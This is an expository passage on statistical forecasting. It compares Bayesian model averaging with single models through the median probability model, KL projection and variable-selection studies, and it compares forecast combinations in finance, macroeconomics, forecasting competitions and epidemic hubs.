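The inflation projection had trouble because a normal distribution has only one peak, and a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing a more flexible target. Bolfarine, Lopes and Carvalho (2025), in *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models*, project complicated models onto averages of a few normal distributions. They start with one normal distribution, add more, and use the KL divergence to judge when to stop. They then project the full posterior distribution onto a summary of that size to show how uncertain the summary is.

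They apply this to the speeds of 82 galaxies. A very flexible model fits the data well but is hard to interpret, so they summarise it with three or four normal distributions, each of which can represent a group of galaxies. For the inflation mixture, a summary with two normal distributions would lose nothing, but it would not be a single simple forecast.

Doctors often estimate a patient's risk with a single equation, a logistic regression with fixed coefficients. In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) argue that doctors should instead use the average risk over all plausible coefficients, because the expected benefit of treatment depends on that average. To keep the convenience of a single equation, Sadatsafavi and Riley calculate the average risk for every patient in the data, then fit a second logistic equation to those averages instead of the patients' actual outcomes.

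In one example, the ordinary equation gave a 61-year-old heart attack patient a 3.6 per cent risk of dying within 30 days. The mixture's average prediction was 4.0 per cent, and the equation refitted to imitate it also gave 4.0. Sadatsafavi and Riley consider 4 per cent a plausible threshold for treatment, so using the refitted equation could change whether a doctor treats the patient.

They also ran simulations with data from 40,830 heart attack patients, fitting models to samples of 250 to 1,000. The average risks generally led to better treatment decisions than the ordinary equation, especially in the smaller samples. With one choice of prior and a treatment threshold of 2 per cent, the ordinary equation would have needed about 327 patients to do as well as the average risks did with 250. The second equation usually performed somewhat worse than the exact averages, though the differences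 between methods were smaller in fully simulated data. Some loss is to be expected, because averaging pulls a patient's risk towards 50 per cent by an amount that depends on how uncertain that patient's forecast is, and one logistic equation can't make a separate adjustment for everyone.

Machine-learning researchers use the same idea, called distillation, to replace a group of neural networks with one network trained to reproduce the group's average probabilities. If three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that a picture shows a cat, the new network's target is 0.6. The usual training objective, −Σ p log q, differs from KL(p‖q) only by a constant, so minimizing it projects the average onto the set of distributions the new network can represent. The target would also be 0.6 if all three networks had given 0.6, so a network trained only on the averages has no information about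 how much the originals disagreed.

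## Does keeping only the probable variables give a better single model?

To project a mixture onto a smaller regression, a forecaster has to search for the variables to keep. Barbieri and Berger avoid this search by keeping each variable for which the models that include it have a total posterior probability of at least one half. Under squared error, this rule gives the best single regression if the variables are uncorrelated, or if each model adds one variable to the model before it. The rule can fail badly when the variables are strongly correlated.

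### The loss from using one regression

The extra squared error from using one model instead of the mixture is the squared gap between their means, which Barbieri and Berger average over the inputs that the regression will meet. Write β_M for the coefficients of model M, counting a missing variable's coefficient as zero, and β̄ for the averaged coefficients. The excess loss is then

R(M) = (β_M − β̄)′ Q (β_M − β̄)

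If each variable is measured from its average, Q contains the variances and covariances of the future inputs. Forecasters usually assume that these will be the same as in the past data. The best single regression has the smallest R, so its predictions are closest to the averaged prediction.

Calculating R for every model takes a lot of work when there are thousands, so Barbieri and Berger looked for a rule that used only the posterior probabilities. They first looked for conditions under which the modal model was best, but to their surprise, every theorem they could prove supported a different model.

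### Inclusion probabilities

A variable's posterior inclusion probability is the sum of the weights of all the models that contain it. Suppose a regression on schooling alone has a weight of 0.40, one on investment alone has 0.30, and one on both has 0.30. Schooling has an inclusion probability of 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, and investment has 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60.

The median probability model keeps every variable whose inclusion probability is at least one half. Here it includes both variables, although the most probable model includes only schooling.

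The proof for uncorrelated variables is short. If the variables are uncorrelated, adding one to a regression doesn't change the least-squares coefficients of the others. With suitable priors, variable i therefore has the same coefficient, bᵢ, in every model that contains it. Write πᵢ for its inclusion probability. Its averaged coefficient is πᵢbᵢ, because it is bᵢ with probability πᵢ and zero otherwise. Let lᵢ be 1 if the chosen model includes the variable and 0 if not, so that the model's coefficient is lᵢbᵢ. If qᵢ is the variance of the variable and the future inputs are also uncorrelated, the excess loss is

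R = Σᵢ bᵢ² qᵢ (lᵢ − πᵢ)²

Each variable has its own term in the loss, so the forecaster can decide on each one separately. Including variable i adds bᵢ²qᵢ(1 − πᵢ)² to the loss, and leaving it out adds bᵢ²qᵢπᵢ². Including it adds less whenever πᵢ is above one half.

If bᵢ²qᵢ is 1 for both schooling and investment, the regression on both has an excess loss of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The modal model has a larger excess loss, 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, because it leaves out a variable that is probably relevant.

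In *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2021), Barbieri, Berger and colleagues extend the result to any prior that treats the coefficients as independent, including priors that allow for occasional very large effects. They also point out that a variable uncorrelated with all the others can be judged by its own inclusion probability, no matter how the others are related to each other.

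### When the median model differs from the modal model

The two models are the same whenever one model has more than half the probability. Each variable in that model then has an inclusion probability above one half, and every other variable's inclusion probability is below one half. The two models are also the same if each model's probability is the product of separate probabilities for including or excluding each variable.

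Otherwise the median model can be quite improbable. Barbieri and Berger analyse an experiment on how a chemical process depends on the concentration of a reactant, the amount of catalyst and the interaction between them. They compare the full model, which includes all three effects, with the three models that each leave out one. In one version of the analysis, using a prior that they advise against, the model without the interaction has a probability of 0.456 and the full model has 0.134. But the interaction is in the other three models, which gives it an inclusion probability of 0.544, so the median model is the full model. Its excess loss is 9.41, against 10.03 for the modal model.

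The median model may also be missing from the model set, unless the set contains every combination of variables or its only restrictions are of the form "a model with this variable must also have that one". *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors* (2022) gives an example with four quantities, A, B, C and D, some of which may be equal. Three models are equally probable: A = B and C = D; B = C = D; and A = B = C. The equalities A = B, B = C and C = D each have probability 2/3, so the median model would include all three. Together they imply A = C, but that has a probability of only 1/3, so the median model would also have to exclude it. One remedy is to choose the valid model closest to the averaged probabilities.

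*A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) describes another option, the posterior weighted median. The forecaster lists the models' predictions from lowest to highest and takes the one at which the running total of the models' weights reaches one half. This always gives a prediction, but the model it comes from may change with the inputs, so the method doesn't help a user who wants one equation.

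### Nested models

In a nested sequence, each model contains all the variables of the one before it plus one more, as in autoregressions with one past value (or lag), two lags and so on. To find the median model, the forecaster adds up the models' probabilities, starting from the smallest model, and stops at the model where the total reaches one half.

Barbieri (2019), in *(Predictive) model selection*, illustrates this with polynomials.

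| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Running total | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The most probable model has degree 4, but the median model is the cubic because the fourth power has an inclusion probability of only 0.38 + 0.05 = 0.43. If the columns were autoregressions with one to five lags, the median model would have three lags.

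The powers of a variable are usually correlated, and so are successive lags, but the rule for nested models doesn't need uncorrelated variables. It needs future inputs that resemble past ones, and coefficient estimates that are proportional to least squares with the same factor in every model. Barbieri and Berger show that enlarging a model from j variables to j + 1 then changes its excess loss by

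R(j + 1) − R(j) = [1 − 2 Pr(more than j variables)] × dⱼ

where dⱼ is the average squared change in the forecasts when the extra variable enters. Since dⱼ is positive, enlarging the model reduces the loss as long as the larger models have more than half the probability. In the polynomial example, the bracket is 1 − 2 × 0.72 = −0.44 for the step from degree 2 to 3, and 1 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.14 for the step from 3 to 4.

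Correlation between the variables does no harm here because they enter in a fixed order. Each new variable adds only the part that the earlier ones don't predict, and these parts are uncorrelated with each other.

For autoregressions, the theorem covers only forecasts one period ahead. A forecast two periods ahead depends on products of the coefficients, so averaging the coefficients no longer gives the averaged forecast, and the proof doesn't apply.

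### A simulation with polynomials

Barbieri and Berger tested the nested rule on a curve from a 1983 paper by Ritei Shibata, −log(1 − x). The models were polynomials of increasing degree, so none was exactly right. The expected loss was the squared gap between the estimated and true curves, averaged over many simulated data sets. These are the results under the first of three priors:

| Observations | Error variance | Modal model | Median model | Averaging |
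|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

With 30 observations, the median model closed two thirds of the gap between the modal model and averaging. With 2,000 observations it closed only a quarter, but the differences were small at that sample size. Under another prior, the median model with 30 observations did as well as averaging, with a loss of 0.80 compared with 0.81.

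The median models were larger than the modal models. With 30 observations, they averaged 10 terms rather than 8 under the first prior, and 16 rather than 10 under the second. The median model may therefore not suit a user who wants a single model because inputs are expensive.

Shibata had used the curve to show that BIC, a common score for choosing models, could predict poorly. Many statisticians took this as evidence that Bayesian model selection fails when no model is right. Barbieri and Berger reply that BIC approximates the logarithm of a model's posterior probability, so choosing by BIC at best finds the modal model. In this setting, the Bayesian choice for prediction is the median model. In the simulation with 30 observations, BIC had a loss of 1.14, but part of its disadvantage came from its least-squares coefficients, which were less accurate than the Bayesian estimates.

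### Why the weights are not enough

Barbieri and Berger illustrate the general problem by drawing each model as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the two models' forecasts. The mixture's mean forecast is also a point, at the weighted average of the models' points, and the best single model is the one nearest to it.

With two models, the average lies on the line between them, so the more probable model is the nearer one, as Clyde and Iversen observed. With three models, the average lies in the triangle they form, and the nearest corner depends on the triangle's shape. If all three sides are equal, the most probable model is best. Otherwise the posterior probabilities alone don't determine which model is best, and it can even be one with a probability of zero.

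The earlier growth regressions, in which schooling and investment are correlated, give an example. Schooling has a variance of 4, investment has one of 3.44, and their covariance is 2.4. The regression on both variables is 0.2 × schooling + 0.5 × investment. When each is used alone, the coefficient is 0.5 for schooling and 0.64 for investment. Suppose the two single-variable regressions each have a probability of one half, and the regression on both has almost none. The averaged equation is then 0.25 × schooling + 0.32 × investment. The excess loss is 0.22 for each single-variable regression, but only 0.08 for the regression on both.

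The forecaster in this example is sure that only one of the two variables belongs in the equation, but doesn't know which. The averaged forecast uses both as a hedge, and the single model closest to it is the regression on both.

The median rule gets this example right only because both inclusion probabilities are exactly one half. If the weights are 0.51 for schooling and 0.49 for investment, the median model and the modal model are both the regression on schooling alone. Its excess loss is 0.21, while the excess loss of the regression on both variables is still only 0.08.

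### Hald's data

Barbieri and Berger also apply the rule where their theorems don't hold. Hald's data, a textbook example, consist of 13 measurements of the heat given off by hardening cement and four highly correlated explanatory variables. The researchers gave all 16 possible regressions the same prior probability and calculated R for each. The seven most probable are:

| Variables | Probability | Excess loss |
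|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0.275 | 8.19 |
| x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.191 | 0.18 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.171 | 1.21 |
| x₁, x₃, x₄ | 0.160 | 1.71 |
| x₁, x₄ | 0.108 | 29.73 |
| All four | 0.050 | 0.47 |
| x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.041 | 20.42 |

The inclusion probabilities of x₁ to x₄ are 0.955, 0.728, 0.426 and 0.553, so the median model is {x₁, x₂, x₄}. It has the smallest loss of all 16 regressions. The loss of the modal model, {x₁, x₂}, is about 45 times as large. The modal model contains neither x₃ nor x₄, although the probability that at least one of them belongs in the model is 0.72. The regression with all four variables has a probability of only 0.050 but the second-smallest loss, 0.47.

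The modal model predicts nearly as well as the average, and its loss looks small compared with the 2,652 for a regression with no variables. These losses are totals over the 13 observations, so the modal model's excess squared error is about 0.63 per forecast.

The median model can also be less sensitive to the prior than the modal model. Barbieri and Berger repeated the analysis with a nested sequence that starts with x₄ and adds x₁, x₃ and x₂ in turn. With equal prior probabilities, {x₁, x₃, x₄} is both the modal and the median model. With a prior that favours smaller models, {x₁, x₄} narrowly becomes the modal model, 0.450 to 0.446. The median model is still {x₁, x₃, x₄}, which remains the best choice.

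### Nearly identical predictors

Barbieri and Berger credit Clyde with an example in which the median model fails. Suppose a forecaster has five nearly identical measures of schooling, each of which predicts growth almost perfectly. The forecaster considers five regressions with one measure each and a sixth with only a constant. After seeing the data, the forecaster gives the constant-only model almost no probability and each of the others about 0.20. Every measure then has an inclusion probability of about 0.20, so the median model drops all five and forecasts the same growth for every country.

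The modal rule, which near-duplicates can also mislead, does well in this example because the modal model is one of the five good regressions.

Barbieri and colleagues study a case where the correct rule is known. Some variables are uncorrelated, one of them appears in several identical copies, and the coefficients have a g-prior, the kind Ley and Steel used for growth. The best model then treats the copies as a single variable. It includes at least one copy if the probability that at least one belongs in the model is above one half.

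Suppose a variable has two copies. Models with only the first copy have a total probability of 0.35, as do models with only the second. Models with both have 0.10, and models with neither have 0.20. Each copy has an inclusion probability of 0.45, which is below one half, so the median model excludes both. But the probability that at least one belongs is 0.80. The squared distance from the averaged forecast is 0.80² = 0.64 times the variable's squared effect if the variable is left out, and 0.20² = 0.04 times that effect if it is included.

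Having several copies of a variable can cause the median model to wrongly exclude the group, but not to wrongly include it. If each copy has an inclusion probability above one half, so does the group, and the median model correctly includes it.

### How the prior treats duplicates

Analysts commonly give every combination of variables the same prior probability. With four copies of a variable, 15 of the 16 combinations of copies include at least one, so the prior strongly favours including the variable. For 100 observations and a variable almost uncorrelated with the outcome, the formulas of Barbieri and colleagues still give a posterior probability of about 0.60 that at least one copy belongs. Each copy has an inclusion probability of only 0.32, so the median model drops the variable. The median model may well forecast better here than the mixture, which includes a useless variable because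 of a poor prior.

If the variable is useful, the median model keeps it only when the evidence is strong. Under the same prior, each of the k copies reaches an inclusion probability of one half when the group's inclusion probability reaches 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.94 for four copies and 0.999 for ten.

A forecaster can correct the prior by giving the whole group a probability of one half. With four copies, each then has a prior inclusion probability of about 0.16. This correction improves the mixture but worsens the median model. Even if the data make it certain that the variable matters, each copy has an inclusion probability of 0.32, so the median model drops them all.

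Barbieri and colleagues think that dropping a group of variables that is crucial for prediction usually does more harm than including a useless one, so the median model's occasional advantage over the mixture is not very reassuring. In *Bayesian Variable Selection Under Collinearity*, Ghosh and Ghattas (2015) advise forecasters to routinely check the correlations among the variables and to calculate joint inclusion probabilities for those that are strongly correlated.

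### How often does correlation matter?

Exact copies are an extreme case. To study milder cases, Barbieri and colleagues tested a grid of possible correlations among two or three variables and the outcome, with 10, 50 or 100 observations. For each combination, they checked whether the median and modal models had the smallest excess loss.

| Correlation between variables | Two variables: median best | Two variables: modal best | Three variables: median best | Three variables: modal best |
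|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 71% | 71% | 63% |

Both rules clearly do worse as the correlation rises, although the percentages describe the grid rather than the problems that forecasters usually meet. With two variables, the two rules chose the same model in 97 per cent of all cases. When they differed, the median model had the smaller loss in 162 cases and the modal model in 44. When either rule failed, it nearly always chose too few variables, as in the schooling and investment example.

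The median model's lead is less clear with three variables and a correlation of 0.9. It was the best model more often than the modal model, but its loss was on average 1.46 times the best model's, compared with 1.41 times for the modal model, so it tended to fall further short when it was not the best.

In *Supplementary Material to "The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables"*, Barbieri and colleagues simulated five variables that all affected the outcome equally and had correlations of 0.99 with each other. All 32 models had the same prior probability. With 10 observations, the modal model had the smaller loss in 51 per cent of the data sets and the median model in 5 per cent. With 50 observations, the median model had the smaller loss in 38 per cent and the modal model in 6 per cent. Clyde's example suggests why the median model did worse with 10 observations. With little data,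 every variable's inclusion probability may be below one half, even if the group is clearly useful.

The researchers then repeated the simulation with a prior that gave each model size the same total probability. The two rules now chose the same model in every data set. With 50 observations, that model was best 56 per cent of the time, whereas the median model had been best only 16 per cent of the time when every model had the same prior probability. The choice of prior can therefore matter more than the choice between the two rules. The percentages don't show which prior gives better forecasts, because each measures closeness to a different mixture.

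Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in an earlier version of *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, also tried a form of projection. They fitted a regression to the averaged predictions, with the kind of penalty on the coefficients that Nott and Leng use. With two variables, a well-chosen penalty selected the best model almost every time when the correlation was 0.5, but far less often when it was 0.9. If the model set is small enough, the forecaster can avoid all these approximations by calculating R for every model, as Barbieri and Berger did for Hald's data.

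## How much accuracy does a single model give up?

A well-chosen single model is usually only slightly less accurate than an average weighted by posterior probabilities. In a test on about 95,000 time series, choosing roughly the most probable model instead of averaging made the errors 1 to 2 per cent larger. The loss can be much greater when the forecaster has few data and chooses from a long list of models. An average with better weights can be more accurate than both the single model and the posterior-weighted average. Some single models are more accurate than every average, but they are hard to identify in advance.

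### Choosing among 100 variables

Piironen and Vehtari compared ten ways of choosing variables for a regression. They simulated data with 100 possible variables, in groups of five. Only the 15 variables in three of the groups affected the outcome, with effects in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1 between groups. Noise made up 30 per cent of the outcome's variance. Variables in the same group had a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and each data set had 100, 200 or 400 observations. They generated 50 data sets for each combination of correlation and sample size, or 450 in all.

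Their benchmark was a Bayesian model average over the possible sets of variables. They measured each chosen model's average log score on 1,000 new observations and subtracted the benchmark's. A difference of zero means the single model forecast as well as the benchmark, and −0.1 means its density at the actual outcome was typically about 10 per cent lower.

Four methods relied on the model average or its probabilities: the modal model, the median probability model, a version of the closest-member rule, and projection. For the last two, the researchers took the smallest model with 95 per cent of the explanatory power. The other six methods, which estimated each model's accuracy from the data, were cross-validation, two information criteria (which correct a model's fit to past data for its flexibility), and three criteria based on squared error.

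With 100 observations, those six methods chose models that forecast about as badly as a model with no variables, or worse. They did reasonably well only with 400 observations. The four methods based on the model average chose smaller models and came much closer to the average's accuracy. Projection came closest, most clearly with 100 observations, but it kept more variables than the other three.

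The projected models forecast better because they were fitted to the average's predictions, which carry information from the variables left out. Ranking variables by their inclusion probabilities was slightly better at separating the relevant ones from the irrelevant, so projection's advantage did not come from finding the right variables. Even with 100 observations, projected models with about 10 to 15 variables forecast nearly as well as the average, although they did not yet include all the relevant variables.

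Projection was also more consistent. It found models close to the average in every data set, whereas the models found by cross-validation or by ranking inclusion probabilities varied a lot in accuracy when data were scarce. The average usually beat every model the searches found, and when a single model did better, the margin was small.

### Selection-induced overfitting

The six methods did badly because they compared too many models using noisy estimates. Piironen and Vehtari write the estimated score of model k as

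gₖ = uₖ + eₖ

where uₖ is the model's true expected score and eₖ is the error in the estimate. A forecaster who takes the model with the highest gₖ tends to get one with a large positive eₖ.

Suppose 100 models forecast equally well, and the errors in their estimated scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will on average be 0.25 too high. With only two models, it would be 0.06 too high. A search that starts with no variables and adds the best remaining one at each step until it has used all 100 variables compares 5,050 models. Many of these models are similar, so their errors are correlated and the problem is less severe than it would be with 5,050 independent errors, but it is still serious.

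Here the 100 models were equally good, so the choice only made the forecaster overconfident. When the models differ, the chosen model may also be worse than some of those rejected. In the simulation, searches by cross-validation found models that scored high in cross-validation but much lower on new data. Cross-validation gives a nearly unbiased estimate for any one model chosen beforehand, but picking the model with the highest score biases the estimate upward.

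A biased method with less noise can therefore pick the better model more often. Suppose model A's true score is 0.05 higher than model B's. An unbiased estimate of the difference, with a standard error of 0.10, will rank B higher 31 per cent of the time. A biased estimate that averages only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.01, will rank B higher only 2 per cent of the time. Comparing models with a reference model is like using the biased estimate. It has bias because the reference model differs from the truth, but it has less noise because the forecaster averages over all the outcomes the reference model predicts instead of relying on a small sample of observed ones.

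A forecaster who searches by projection must still choose how many variables to keep, and this choice could also overfit. Piironen and Vehtari tested it with an extra layer of held-out data. They set a limit on the loss of log score and took the smallest model that had at least a given probability of staying within it. On average, the chosen models stayed within the limit when the required probability was 95 per cent, but some did not when it was 5 per cent. The projpred developers' rule is closer to the 5 per cent requirement, because it accepts a model within one standard error of the reference model, which can mean a 16 per cent chance of matching it.

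### Five real data sets

Piironen and Vehtari then repeated the comparison on real data.

| Data set | Outcome | Variables | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Crime rate | 102 | 1,992 |
| Ionosphere | One of two classes | 33 | 351 |
| Sonar | One of two classes | 60 | 208 |
| Ovarian cancer | One of two classes | 1,536 | 54 |
| Colon cancer | One of two classes | 2,000 | 62 |

For the crime data, models were chosen using 100, 200 or 400 observations and tested on the rest, with 50 random splits for each size. For the smaller data sets, models were tested by cross-validation, with the whole selection repeated each time.

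Projection was again the most reliable method and came close to the average on all five. The modal and median models generally did better than the methods that overfitted, but each did poorly on some of the data.

The median model did especially badly on the two cancer data sets, where almost every variable had an inclusion probability below one half. Both data sets had far more variables than patients, so many variables could probably stand in for one another, as in Clyde's example with five measures of schooling. The researchers also used a prior under which the expected number of relevant variables was only about one, which they considered necessary to avoid overfitting with so few observations.

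The 95 per cent threshold kept too few variables for the ionosphere and sonar data, and more than necessary for the cancer data and for the crime data with 100 observations. On the ovarian data, a model with about the five most probable variables forecast better than the average. The researchers discovered that exception only by looking at the held-out results, so it doesn't provide a rule for finding such models. If the variables cost nothing to collect, Piironen and Vehtari would use them all.

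### Six models of stock returns

These experiments concern regression and classification. Time-series forecasters can see how each model performs as new data arrive, and several studies use this approach to compare single models with averages.

*Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) used six models to forecast daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Each model used returns from the previous 1,250 trading days to forecast the next day's return. The forecasts covered 7,324 trading days, from December 1976 to December 2005.

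| Forecast | Total log score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | −9,317.5 |
| Second-best single model | −9,336.6 |
| Average, weights updated daily from past scores | −9,267.8 |
| Average, equal weights on three of the models | −9,265.6 |
| Average, best fixed weights in hindsight | −9,264.8 |

The best single model allows for changing volatility and occasional extreme days. Its lead of 19.1 over the runner-up would amount to posterior odds of about 200 million to one if the scores were log marginal likelihoods. The scores differ somewhat from log marginal likelihoods because each forecast used only about the most recent five years of data, but the posterior probabilities would clearly still heavily favor the best model. A Bayesian model average would therefore be almost identical to its most probable model, and using that model alone would lose practically no accuracy.

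Both would have scored about 50 less than the average with updated weights, which used only information available at the time. That is 0.007 a day over 7,324 days, so the average typically gave the actual return a density 0.7 per cent higher than the best model did. The equal-weight result looks even better, but Geweke and Amisano chose its three models with hindsight, taking those with positive weights in the best pool.

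Of the three models, the one that scored best alone added the least to the combination. Dropping it and choosing new weights lowered the hindsight score by 15.5, whereas dropping the runner-up lowered it by 31.3. A model adds most to an average when it does well on days when the others do badly.

### Three models of the American economy

Geweke and Amisano, in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, tested three models of a kind many central banks use. One is based on economic theory, one predicts each series from the recent values of all the series, and one summarises a larger set of series with three common factors. Each model forecast seven economic series, including output growth and inflation, one quarter ahead. The figures are average log scores per quarter.

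| | 1966–2010 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-based model | −6.187 | −7.360 | −4.760 | −8.915 |
| Recent-values model | −6.295 | −8.016 | −4.477 | −8.946 |
| Factor model | −6.107 | −7.117 | −4.809 | −9.065 |
| Equal weights | −5.803 | −6.853 | −4.493 | −8.660 |

From the early 1970s, Bayesian averaging put almost all its weight on the factor model. The average's total log score can't be higher than the best model's, and if the three models start out equally probable, it can't be more than log 3, or 1.10, lower. The second limit follows from the inequality that limited the mixture's loss in Poland and Hutter's analysis. Over 179 quarters it is at most 0.006 a quarter, so the Bayesian average and the factor model practically tied.

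Equal weights beat both the Bayesian average and its most probable model by about 0.30 a quarter, so the choice of weights mattered far more here than the choice between those two. The factor model's density at the actual outcome was typically only 74 per cent of the equally weighted average's.

A single model beat equal weights in only one period, from 1985 to 2007, when the economy was unusually stable and the recent-values model scored 0.017 higher per quarter. But that model had been by far the worst of the three before 1985. A forecaster who chose a model in 1985 by its past scores would have picked the factor model, which went on to score 0.32 lower per quarter than equal weights.

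A simpler example in the same paper shows how a poor model can improve an average. One model describes the data well most of the time but gives outcomes below 3 a probability of less than 0.1 per cent, although their true probability is about 5 per cent. The other is worse overall but allows for those outcomes. After 100 observations, the better model's expected log score is −269.1 and the worse model's is −307.5, so the posterior probability of the worse model is practically zero. Giving the worse model a weight of 9 per cent would raise the expected score to −230.3, close to the true distribution's −225.3. Posterior probabilities favour the model with the best record, even when a mixture would forecast better. Stacking avoids this by choosing weights that improve the mixture's score.

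### Forecasting competitions

The best-known evidence for averaging comes from forecasting competitions, and most of it concerns equal weights. Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon ran the first M competition with 1,001 series, and a simple average did better than the individual methods. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews this result and those of the later M4 competition, where an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series and the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts.

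Simple averages of forecasts often do better than weighted averages that should be superior in theory, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. This is partly because equal weights don't have to be estimated, so they contain no estimation error. But Wang and colleagues point out that averaging helps little when the forecasts rely on similar methods and the same data, because they then tend to miss in the same direction.

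A high ranking for an average doesn't show how it compares with the most probable model. *Model combinations through revised base-rates* (Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis, 2021) provides a closer test, using 95,434 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions. It used six models for yearly data and fifteen for quarterly and monthly data, all from the exponential smoothing family, which forecasts a series from gradually updated estimates of its level, trend and seasonal pattern.

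The researchers chose one model for each series by BIC, and also averaged the models' forecasts with weights proportional to e^(−BIC/2). If the models have equal prior probabilities, this roughly compares the most probable model with Bayesian averaging. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the average error of the point forecasts, scaled so that series are comparable, and a score for 95 per cent intervals that penalises width and misses. Lower figures are better.

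| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Point forecasts** | | | |
| One model, chosen by BIC | 3.412 | 1.166 | 0.949 |
| Average, BIC weights | 3.351 | 1.152 | 0.942 |
| Average, equal weights | 3.231 | 1.174 | 0.948 |
| **Intervals** | | | |
| One model, chosen by BIC | 33.18 | 9.50 | 8.18 |
| Average, BIC weights | 31.65 | 9.33 | 8.10 |
| Average, equal weights | 29.23 | 9.10 | 8.21 |

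The average with BIC weights beat the single model every time, but by small margins. Its point forecast errors were 0.7 to 1.8 per cent lower, and its interval scores were 0.9 to 4.6 per cent lower. An equally weighted average did much better than both on yearly data, but its point forecasts were slightly worse than the single model's on quarterly data, and its intervals were slightly worse on monthly data.

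In a test on the yearly series, BIC chose the most accurate of the six models only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a random choice. Always using the model that was most often the best would have been right 29 per cent of the time, but that policy had a larger average error than BIC (3.512 against 3.412). A model can be the most accurate more often and still have a larger average error if its errors on the remaining series are large.

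Petropoulos and colleagues used such records to set better weights. When BIC picked a model, they weighted each candidate by how often it had turned out best in other cases where BIC picked that same model. For monthly series, this reduced the point forecast error to 0.916, 3.5 per cent less than the single model's. The weights reflect how often BIC is wrong, which weights based on a single series can't do.

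### When equal weights do worse than one model

An equally weighted average can do badly if it includes poor models. Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, tested all 30 exponential smoothing models on 2,426 series, including monthly competition data, American inventories, a British manufacturer's weekly sales and a supermarket chain's daily sales. They forecast up to 18 periods ahead from 19 starting dates and compared each method's mean absolute error with that of a single model chosen by AICc, an information criterion designed to pick models that predict well rather than the most probable one.

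| Method | Error relative to one model chosen by AICc |
|---|---|
| All 30 models, equal weights | 1.040 |
| One model, chosen by cross-validation | 1.006 |
| All 30 models, cross-validation weights | 0.991 |
| All 30 models, AICc weights | 0.987 |
| Best half of the models, cross-validation weights | 0.983 |

Compared with the single model, averaging every model with equal weights increased the error by 4 per cent, while averaging with AICc weights reduced it by 1.3 per cent. The direction of each difference was the same in all four collections of series.

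The list of models probably explains why equal weights did so much worse here than on the yearly competition data. Petropoulos and colleagues used the default list in a popular forecasting program, which leaves out models that tend to be hard to estimate or to produce explosive forecasts. Kourentzes and colleagues included those models, so equal weights gave the unsuitable ones as much influence as the rest, while weights based on fit gave them almost none. Discarding the worst models before averaging helped when the weights came from cross-validation, but made hardly any difference with AICc weights, which were already close to zero for those models.

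None of these time-series studies compares the modal model with a KL projection. Petropoulos and colleagues tested something close to the modal model but no projection. McLatchie, Alonzo Matamoros and colleagues projected ARMA models and compared them with those chosen by a program that uses an information criterion. Projection did better than the modal model in Piironen and Vehtari's regressions, and it may well do better in time series too, but that is an extrapolation.

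### Forecasts of epidemics

In the United States, research teams send weekly forecasts of hospital admissions to public hubs, which combine them. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that the official evaluation for the 2024–25 influenza season covered 38 models, with forecasts for 53 places up to three weeks ahead. The hubs score forecasts with the weighted interval score, which combines the errors of prediction intervals of several widths, so a lower score is better.

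The main COVID-19 ensemble takes the median of the submitted forecasts, weighting every team equally. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) notes that this ensemble isn't always the most accurate on a given date but performs more stably over time than other models in the hub.

Single models have beaten these ensembles. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI system that was used to develop and select a COVID-19 forecasting model for each period of the 2024–25 season, based on the previous six weeks of data. Its forecasts had an average score of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble (lower is better), and were better in a majority of places. Because the selected model could change from one period to the next, the result supports frequent reselection more than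 it supports using one fixed model. Some of the system's other successful models recombined existing ones.

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares single models with several kinds of average over two influenza seasons. A linear pool is a mixture of the models' predictive distributions, whereas the median and mean ensembles average the forecasts' quantiles.

| Forecast | Interval score | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
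|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 31.9 | 85% |
| MOBS-GLEAM | 33.4 | 70% |
| PSI-DICE | 34.3 | 78% |
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 96% |
| Median ensemble | 37.7 | 81% |
| Mean ensemble | 39.5 | 78% |

The three best single models scored better than every average, although the third only narrowly beat the linear pool. But the three models' 95 per cent intervals were much too narrow, while the linear pool's were about right. A hospital that plans for the upper end of the interval might reasonably prefer the pool for its greater spread, even though its score was 8 per cent worse than the best model's.

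A user would also have had to know in advance which model to pick. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists the top five forecasts in each season. CMU-TimeSeries and PSI-DICE were among them in 2022–23 but not in 2023–24. Three forecasts appear in both lists, and two of them are ensembles, including the official one.

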